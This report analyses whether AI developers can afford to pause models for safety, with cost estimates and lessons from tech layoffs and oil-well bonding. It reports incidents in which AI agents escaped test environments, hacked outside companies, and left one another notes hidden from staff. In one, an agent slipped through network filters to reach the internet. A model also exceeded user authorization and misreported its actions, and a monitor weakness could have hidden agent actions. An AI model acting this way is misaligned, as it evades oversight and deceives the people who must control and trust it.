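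Business customers have reasons to pay for reliability, since an agent with access to a company's systems can do expensive damage. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Axios attributed its lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on them. The Business Times reported that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from more than 1,500 nine months earlier. Investors were also eager to buy its shares, even though its prospectus listed many dangers.

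These facts are compatible with a reward for safety, but the coding ability of Anthropic's models and the company's rapid growth could explain them equally well. A better test would compare models of similar ability and price to see whether customers pay more for the safer one or leave a developer after an incident. No public study of frontier developers does this.

Any reward from investors for reliability would also be weakest for preventing the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors cannot profit from choosing the more careful company if nobody survives, so even a market that rewards reliability gives companies little reason to spend money on preventing extinction.

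## Can an AI developer afford to delay or stop a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic can both afford to delay a model for a few weeks, and both did so in 2026. A six-month delay could use up most of OpenAI's money by the end of 2027, while Anthropic could pay for one and still have about $200 billion. But Anthropic wants any general slowdown to include its rivals, so competition seems to be a bigger obstacle to a long delay there than money. At OpenAI, the two obstacles are hard to separate.

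The table lists the main delays that developers attributed to safety in 2026. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error. Pretraining is the earlier and more expensive stage, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was a very capable hacker | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Sales, smaller training runs and other research |
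| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | 6 to 11 days | Sales |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | A release planned for October | Cancelled, with a successor on 17 November | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into outside systems during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Sales and other training |
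| Anthropic, next model | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and smaller-scale research |
| Meta, a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | The model's release | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

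Immediately after the hack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

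OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, less than a month after announcing the slowdown. It initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, although Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue. This restriction could reduce OpenAI's sales long after the training pause ended.

OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that its staff did not know about. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI spent part of the August pause installing protections that a careful company would already have had.

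### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet, this time during a training run that was supposed to be offline. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for other routes, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

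Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under procedures OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts.

OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the incident and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to OpenAI, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident, and OpenAI disclosed the wider pause on 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

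During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. On 22 October, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

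In the same month, OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade-off".

Customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult, and OpenAI had designed this model to need less human help. But in July, OpenAI had described how the same persistence led another model to look for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Making a model safer in this respect can therefore make it less useful, and this loss continues after the release.

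GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended October release date. The wait had some benefit, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from shorter outputs, which should make the model cheaper to use.

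The launch came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was trying to raise money. OpenAI may have hurried because of this, but it also had an ordinary reason to replace a cancelled product quickly. No public evidence shows that it lowered its standards.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company blamed a test environment mistakenly configured with internet access. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises, according to the prospectus, as reported by The Indian Express. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused those training environments for several weeks.

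Amodei described the longer delay in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. He wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

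Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of its staff, though probably a larger share of its researchers. Reassigning them doesn't raise the wage bill, but it slows Anthropic's progress on capabilities.

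The delay may cost little at first. Chips reserved for pretraining can be used for other work, and since Anthropic has more demand than its computing power can meet, using them to serve customers could raise its revenue for a few weeks. The larger loss would come from releasing the new model late. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but not all of it.

Anthropic had probably disclosed this delay before its listing. It wrote in its October prospectus that it had put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to guard against theft. The length and reason fit the delay Amodei described five weeks later. If they are the same delay, the proceeds of the listing did not prompt it, and investors who read the prospectus knew about it when they bought shares.

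Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quotes Amodei on "costly delays". He does not appear to have published a figure for the cost. Both the release pause and the training delay were still in effect in early December, and Amodei had said he would extend the training delay if security and safety had not improved enough by January.

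### Did Meta and Google delay models for safety?

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He gave the example while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company during a test. Meta does not appear to have published the length or cost of the delay, so the example is little evidence of how much revenue a rich company would give up.

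Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*, but there is no public evidence that it did so for safety, so it would be a mistake to count this as a safety delay. At the end of September, Google announced a more advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, so it may have decided to skip a generation.

In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, and does not appear to have announced a pause in training. Google has the largest reserves of any developer but the weakest public record of stopping, though it may have paused without announcing it.

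### What did OpenAI's two-week pause cost?

The cost of OpenAI's two-week pause in August is the progress and revenue it lost, plus its extra spending on repairs and security, minus anything it saved. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, or about $1.7 billion every two weeks (45 × 14 ÷ 365), but that figure doesn't measure the cost of the pause. OpenAI would have paid its staff and rented its chips during those weeks anyway, and much of its work continued.

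The price of the resources that stood idle gives an estimate of the value of the lost progress. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, so its costs were $23.5 billion. Research and development took about 56% of its spending in 2025. If the share was the same in 2026, research cost $13.1 billion in the quarter, or $2 billion every two weeks. OpenAI lost $0.2 billion if the pause wasted a tenth of that spending, and $1 billion if it wasted half. The lower figure is more likely because some of the idle chips could run the smaller experiments that continued.

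Estimating the cost of a pause from lost revenue gives a different figure. OpenAI told investors that its annual revenue rate would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, and it forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027. If revenue grows in a straight line, the annual rate has to rise by $70 billion during 2027, to $140 billion. A pause that delayed all of this growth by two weeks would reduce 2027 revenue by about $2.7 billion (70 × 14 ÷ 365).

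So the loss could be larger than the cash OpenAI burned during the pause. But $2.7 billion is probably too high, because OpenAI stopped only part of its research and its engineers may have made up some of the lost time. If they made up all of it, the pause cost little beyond the repairs. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not published a total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, less than three hours of OpenAI's cash burn.

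The new monitoring may eventually cost more than the pause, because OpenAI will have to pay for it as long as it trains models this way. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating it).

### Lack of cash or fear of rivals?

OpenAI burns the most cash and needs new investors soonest, yet it made some of the most visible pauses of the year. This suggests that a shortage of cash does not always keep companies from pausing. However, the pauses followed serious incidents, and another hack could have cost OpenAI more than pausing did.

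Investors have noticed this risk. In the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, asks how "model misbehavior" affects AI companies' ability to grow. A company that cares only about profit might also stop training after its agents hack someone, so OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they first appear.

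OpenAI says its motive is safety. In September, it repeated that it would respond to unacceptable risks, including by "slowing or stopping" development, and cited the August pause as an example. It also kept the promise in its Preparedness Framework to hold Astra back while it built safeguards. But that delay lasted only weeks, and the framework allowed OpenAI to proceed once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

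Anthropic's November delay seems to support the buffer claim better. The company had plenty of cash and chose to wait six weeks, though by its own account no incident had forced it to. But the pledge it dropped earlier in the year points to competition. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

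Anthropic's reserves grew from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $239 billion in November 2026, counting the proceeds of its listing. If Anthropic had dropped the pledge for lack of cash, it could have restored it by then, but there is no sign that it has. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as treating a slowdown as a matter for the whole industry and committing Anthropic by itself only to admitting outside evaluators. He also finds that the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

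Under a new policy, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop the next ones, so that each model does not immediately speed up work on its successor. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic could easily pay its bills for the extra 76 days that a 90-day wait would add, so a lack of cash does not explain the shorter period.

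UNN blames the gap on investors who want new models quickly so the company does not fall behind. Investors may have had some influence, since Anthropic's shares had recently traded below their $83 listing price. But the founders control the votes, and they could fear falling behind even if no shareholder complained. Amodei has said the waiting period may get longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for rules that would also bind their rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the industry needed tools to coordinate its pace "across labs and across countries". Amodei wants Congress to require testing and to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

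Such statements commit a company to little, because it can call for a joint slowdown and keep racing until the others agree. Blaming competitors also sounds better than admitting it wants more revenue. Still, Anthropic imposes 14 days on itself while recommending 60 to 90, as one would expect from a company that really does fear its rivals.

OpenAI must persuade investors to keep funding it, and they can compare its newest model with Anthropic's. If a delay left OpenAI behind, raising money would therefore be harder, even if the company had enough cash to cover the delay.

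### Would a company that pauses for two weeks pause for six months?

The table extends the revenue estimate for OpenAI to longer delays and to Anthropic. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $5.3 billion a month, from an average of about $68 billion in the third quarter to $81 billion at the end of October. The table assumes that each company's revenue keeps growing by the same amount each month and that a delay postpones all of that growth. It compares the revenue each company would lose over a year with the estimated $88 billion that OpenAI will have left at the end of 2026 and the $239 billion that Anthropic had after its listing.

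| Length of delay | OpenAI's lost revenue | Share of OpenAI's cash | Anthropic's lost revenue | Share of Anthropic's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $2.7 billion | 3% | $2.4 billion | 1% |
| Six weeks | $8.1 billion | 9% | $7.3 billion | 3% |
| Six months | $35 billion | 40% | $32 billion | 13% |

OpenAI already expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. A six-month delay would raise this to $75 billion if its costs did not fall, and leave it with about $13 billion at the end of the year. It would have to look for new investors without a new model to show them. Anthropic would still have more than $200 billion after the same delay if its business otherwise broke even.

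These figures could be too low for a long delay. Customers who will wait two weeks for a better model may move to a rival within six months, and some may never come back. If every developer stopped at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, and each company would lose much less. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic happened to have parts of their training on hold at the same time, so neither could gain much from the other's pause.

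Short pauses also tend to have a clear end. OpenAI knew which gap its agent had used in September, and could resume once it had closed that gap and tested its defences. No comparable test can show that a much more capable model will behave as intended. A pause to solve that problem might last for years, and managers would have to keep justifying the cost without knowing when it would end.

So far, neither OpenAI's pauses nor Anthropic's delay shows that a developer would accept this. Amodei rejects an open-ended halt. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him calling a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

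Anthropic may face a harder choice in January 2027, when it must decide whether its security is good enough to start pretraining. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra will have been on sale for more than six weeks. If Anthropic waited several more months while OpenAI kept training, that delay would be much stronger evidence than any pause in 2026 that a developer will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety.

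## What would happen to safety spending if AI investment fell sharply?

A sharp fall in AI investment would probably shrink safety budgets. Safety researchers might still benefit if developers cut training by a larger proportion than safety, because developers would then take longer to build dangerous models. Evidence from the last technology downturn is mixed. Twitter kept most of its content moderators while cutting four-fifths of its workforce, but it also lost four-fifths of its safety engineers.

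### What did technology companies cut in 2022 and 2023?

In 2022, interest rates rose quickly, the Nasdaq share index fell by about a third, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began laying people off. These companies' closest equivalents to AI safety staff were trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and fraud on online services, and smaller responsible AI teams.

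Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, putting about $13 billion of debt on the company. The interest was more than $1 billion a year, and Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.1 billion. A week after the purchase, Musk laid off about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees and wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing over $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, said the layoffs included about 15% of the trust and safety organization. Musk also laid off nearly all of a team that studied the ethics of Twitter's algorithms.

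More cuts followed. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator published staff numbers it had obtained from the company. The last row of the table uses figures Musk gave the BBC in April 2023.

| Group | October 2022 | May 2023 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | 80% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | 52% |
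| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | 12% |
| All Twitter employees | just under 8,000 | about 1,500 | about 80% |

The regulator also found that Twitter had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Musk thought Twitter moderated too much, so he might have made the same cuts even if he had bought the company without taking on debt. AI safety researchers are more like the engineers than the contract moderators, since they are expensive and the benefits of their work come later.

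Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. It cut 11,000 jobs that November, or 13% of its staff, and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. Meta made a profit of $23 billion in 2022, but Mark Zuckerberg said he had expanded the company too much during the pandemic. CNBC found more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility among the cuts that Meta reported to the US government. That is about 0.5% of the 21,000, though the filings may not cover every job. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

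Microsoft, which was even more profitable, announced 10,000 layoffs, just under 5% of its staff, in January 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that customers were spending more cautiously and that Microsoft would keep hiring in strategic areas. Five days later, the company announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Microsoft cut seven people from its ethics and society team, equal to about 2% of the nearly 350 working on responsible AI, so the available numbers don't show that it cut this work faster than the rest of its business.

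In 2022 and 2023, Meta and Microsoft were moving money towards AI. If investors lost faith in AI itself, managers would cut the business whose risks safety teams are meant to reduce, and those teams might find it harder to justify their budgets.

### Would a crash make AI development safer or more dangerous?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks these companies can gamble on AI because "the house always wins". They can absorb years of losses, and they own the data centres, the software and the access to customers that every other AI company needs. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* adds that anyone with enough money to survive a crash could buy computing power very cheaply and perhaps speed up their own research. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, would depend on investors and lenders continuing to fund them.

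Neither source predicts that struggling labs would release riskier models. That concern rests on the buffer claim and on the theory that a company close to failure has little left to lose.

A crash could also weaken outside pressure on the companies. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects frontier development to continue because developers have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing. But he thinks politicians would take a crash as proof that warnings about powerful AI were hype. Safety legislation would then lose support even as the technology kept advancing.

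*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view of the politics. It argues that a crash would leave the labs short of money and their executives distracted, while public anger over wasted investment would help campaigners restrict the labs. Like Leicht, it predicts that talk of very powerful AI would fail to persuade people, so it proposes building a coalition around other complaints about AI.

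One reader of the post replied that a slowdown would hurt cloud companies most and make computing cheap, because AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Another described a downward spiral in which model progress slows, investors withdraw, labs cut costs and progress slows further. Transformer also expects a crash to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do.

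Cheap computing could shorten that delay. The post warns that researchers who no longer have to ship products could use it to invent more efficient designs. Laid-off capability researchers might also move into safety work, if there were money to pay them.

Slower training helps safety research only if developers cut safety work by a smaller percentage than capability work. Suppose the industry does 94 units of capability work and 6 units of safety work a year, and is 188 units of capability work away from a dangerous model. The table shows what happens if a crash halves capability work.

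| Cut to safety work | Safety work per year | Years until the dangerous model | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| One third | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| One half | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 80%, as with Twitter's safety engineers | 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 |

Governments and university researchers would gain two years in all three crash cases, even if the developers' own safety teams got less done. The table treats all safety work as equally useful, but some of it may require more capable models, which would arrive later.

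### Which companies does each prediction fit?

The fear of risky releases applies most to OpenAI. Suppose new funding stops and OpenAI's revenue in 2027 is $35 billion below its forecast, the same loss as from a six-month delay. As with the delay, it would end the year with about $13 billion. Halving research spending from its estimated third-quarter rate would save about $26 billion and leave it with $39 billion. If safety made up 6% of OpenAI's research spending, as it does of Anthropic's research computing, ending safety work would save only about $3 billion. If OpenAI ran short of cash, it would therefore save far more by slowing its training than by closing its safety teams.

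But OpenAI's take-or-pay commitments might prevent it from saving the full $26 billion. Slower training would also leave it with older products to sell. Releasing a finished model early would bring in money immediately, so a crash might threaten OpenAI's pre-release testing more than its safety research.

Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long period without new investors. It is more vulnerable to a fall in revenue, because its minimum payments for computing would continue. Some of its customers are start-ups that also depend on investors' money, so a funding crash could reduce Anthropic's revenue. The LessWrong post assumed that Anthropic was losing more than $5 billion a year, which was no longer true by 2026.

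AI Now's prediction fits Alphabet and Microsoft best, since both could stop building data centres and rely on their other businesses. A crash would still hurt both companies, because much of their expected cloud income comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, has warned of "economywide recessions" if the AI boom falters, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A recession would also reduce advertising revenue, which pays for most of what Google and Meta do. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes a similar warning from Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School, who compares the possible damage to the crashes of the early 2000s and 2008.

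If the hyperscalers took over the labs' work, safety might suffer even without further budget cuts, because Google DeepMind and Meta scored below the two labs in the AI Safety Index.

### Can a company put safety money beyond its own reach?

The simplest protection is a ring-fenced budget, which managers promise to spend only on safety. OpenAI's 20% pledge was such a promise, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. A stronger version would define the amount, let an auditor check it and specify a penalty for spending less.

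If AI companies published their safety spending, outsiders could notice a cut. The figures would have to include the total as well as the safety share, because the share can rise during a crash even as safety work shrinks, as in the second row of the table above.

An outside foundation can pay for safety research that no company wants to fund, but its money may disappear in the same crash. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other projects when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and many researchers lost grants they had been counting on. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but its wealth at the time consisted mainly of a stake of about 26% in OpenAI. In a crash, that stake would lose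 value just when OpenAI's own safety budget was in danger.

Nuclear power offers a better model. American reactor owners must show that they can pay to dismantle their plants, usually by building up a trust fund while the plants are still earning money. Owners do not control the trust and can withdraw money only for decommissioning, so they cannot spend it on something else in a bad year.

An AI developer could likewise pay for two years of safety research in advance. Six percent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing is $0.6 billion, so two years at that rate would cost $4.8 billion, or 2% of the money it had after its listing. The same share of OpenAI's estimated research costs would be $6.3 billion, or 7% of what it may have left at the end of 2026. If a crash made computing cheaper, the trust could buy more of it than planned.

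Such a trust would not pay for a delay, which costs far more than research. It would also be harder to design than a decommissioning fund, because no one can estimate the cost of AI safety research or tell when it is finished, whereas engineers can do both for dismantling a reactor.

### What happened when Texas made oil drillers insure themselves?

Lawmakers can also require companies to prove they could pay for the harm they might cause. Texas required this of oil and gas drillers. Owners are supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Many small companies instead went bankrupt and left the state to plug their wells.

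A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to post a bond. Operators could deposit money with the state or buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the operator fails and leaves damage behind. Insurers charge more to operators with weak finances or poor safety records. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this staggered start to separate the effects of the rule from those of oil prices and other events. Operators could not choose their renewal month, so those that had to comply early were otherwise similar to those that complied late.

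About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, which raised the usual rate of departures by almost 70%, according to an earlier version of the study in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015). Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of companies left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Small companies that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

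Environmental damage fell sharply. The appendix reports these changes:

- Companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated.
- Breaches of water-protection rules fell by 25%.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The blowout result is the least certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a fall of 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

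Greater care was only part of the reason for the improvement. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that many small drillers also produced less and that those with the worst records left. Breaches among large drillers did not change noticeably, probably because these firms already had enough assets to lose. Lange and Redlinger (2018) found that stricter oil and gas regulations also drove out smaller operators but did not measurably change the overall pace of drilling. A similar rule for AI might therefore remove the poorest developers without making the richest ones more careful or slowing the industry down.

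### Why did insurance not solve the problem in Texas?

Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Trey Cowan, an energy finance analyst, finds that taxpayers increasingly pay to plug them.

One reason is that the bonds were small. Under the 2001 law, a company with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging one well at $20,000 to $180,000. Bonds are also too small elsewhere. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020 and found that the companies had bought $281 million of bonds against environmental liabilities they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion.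 On federal land, one bond can cover all of an operator's wells in a state. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) gives the minimum as $500,000, which would plug between 3 and 25 wells at typical costs.

Rich companies can also pass their liabilities to poor ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to move to lower-revenue companies. The new owners produce about as much from the wells but are less likely to plug them. The study used records from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). An AI developer could similarly sell a risky product through a subsidiary with few assets, so an insurance rule would have to cover the parent company too.

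### Could insurance cover an AI catastrophe?

Insurers know roughly what it costs to plug a well and how often drillers fail, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and the worst ones could cost more than any insurer owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A premium that covered the whole risk would be at least $10 billion a year. But an insurer's liability is limited, like the developer's. An insurer with $20 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. It could sell the policy for slightly more than $20 million, which would give the developer little reason to be careful.

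Insurers could not cover the loss in this example by sharing the risk. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, or 7% of the loss, and they also need that money for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurance also could not compensate for human extinction caused by an AI system, because no one would survive to make a claim.

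American nuclear reactor owners pool the risk of large accidents. They insure each site for $500 million, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the extra cost. The law caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for the rest. An AI pool would have only a handful of large developers to share the cost, and a cap would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

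Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested punishing near misses instead. If a developer caused a small accident that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster, a court would add damages for that larger risk. The developer would pay while it still had money and the potential victims were still alive. Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance. The approach would work only if smaller accidents usually came before disasters and a court could connect the two.

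### Does any law require a safety budget or proof of ability to pay?

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to set a minimum safety budget for frontier developers or require them to prove they could pay for a catastrophe. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act calls for companies to give the people responsible for managing those risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it specifies no amounts.

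California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond for that amount or proof that they can cover it themselves. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020. The European Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, and withdrew that proposal in 2025.
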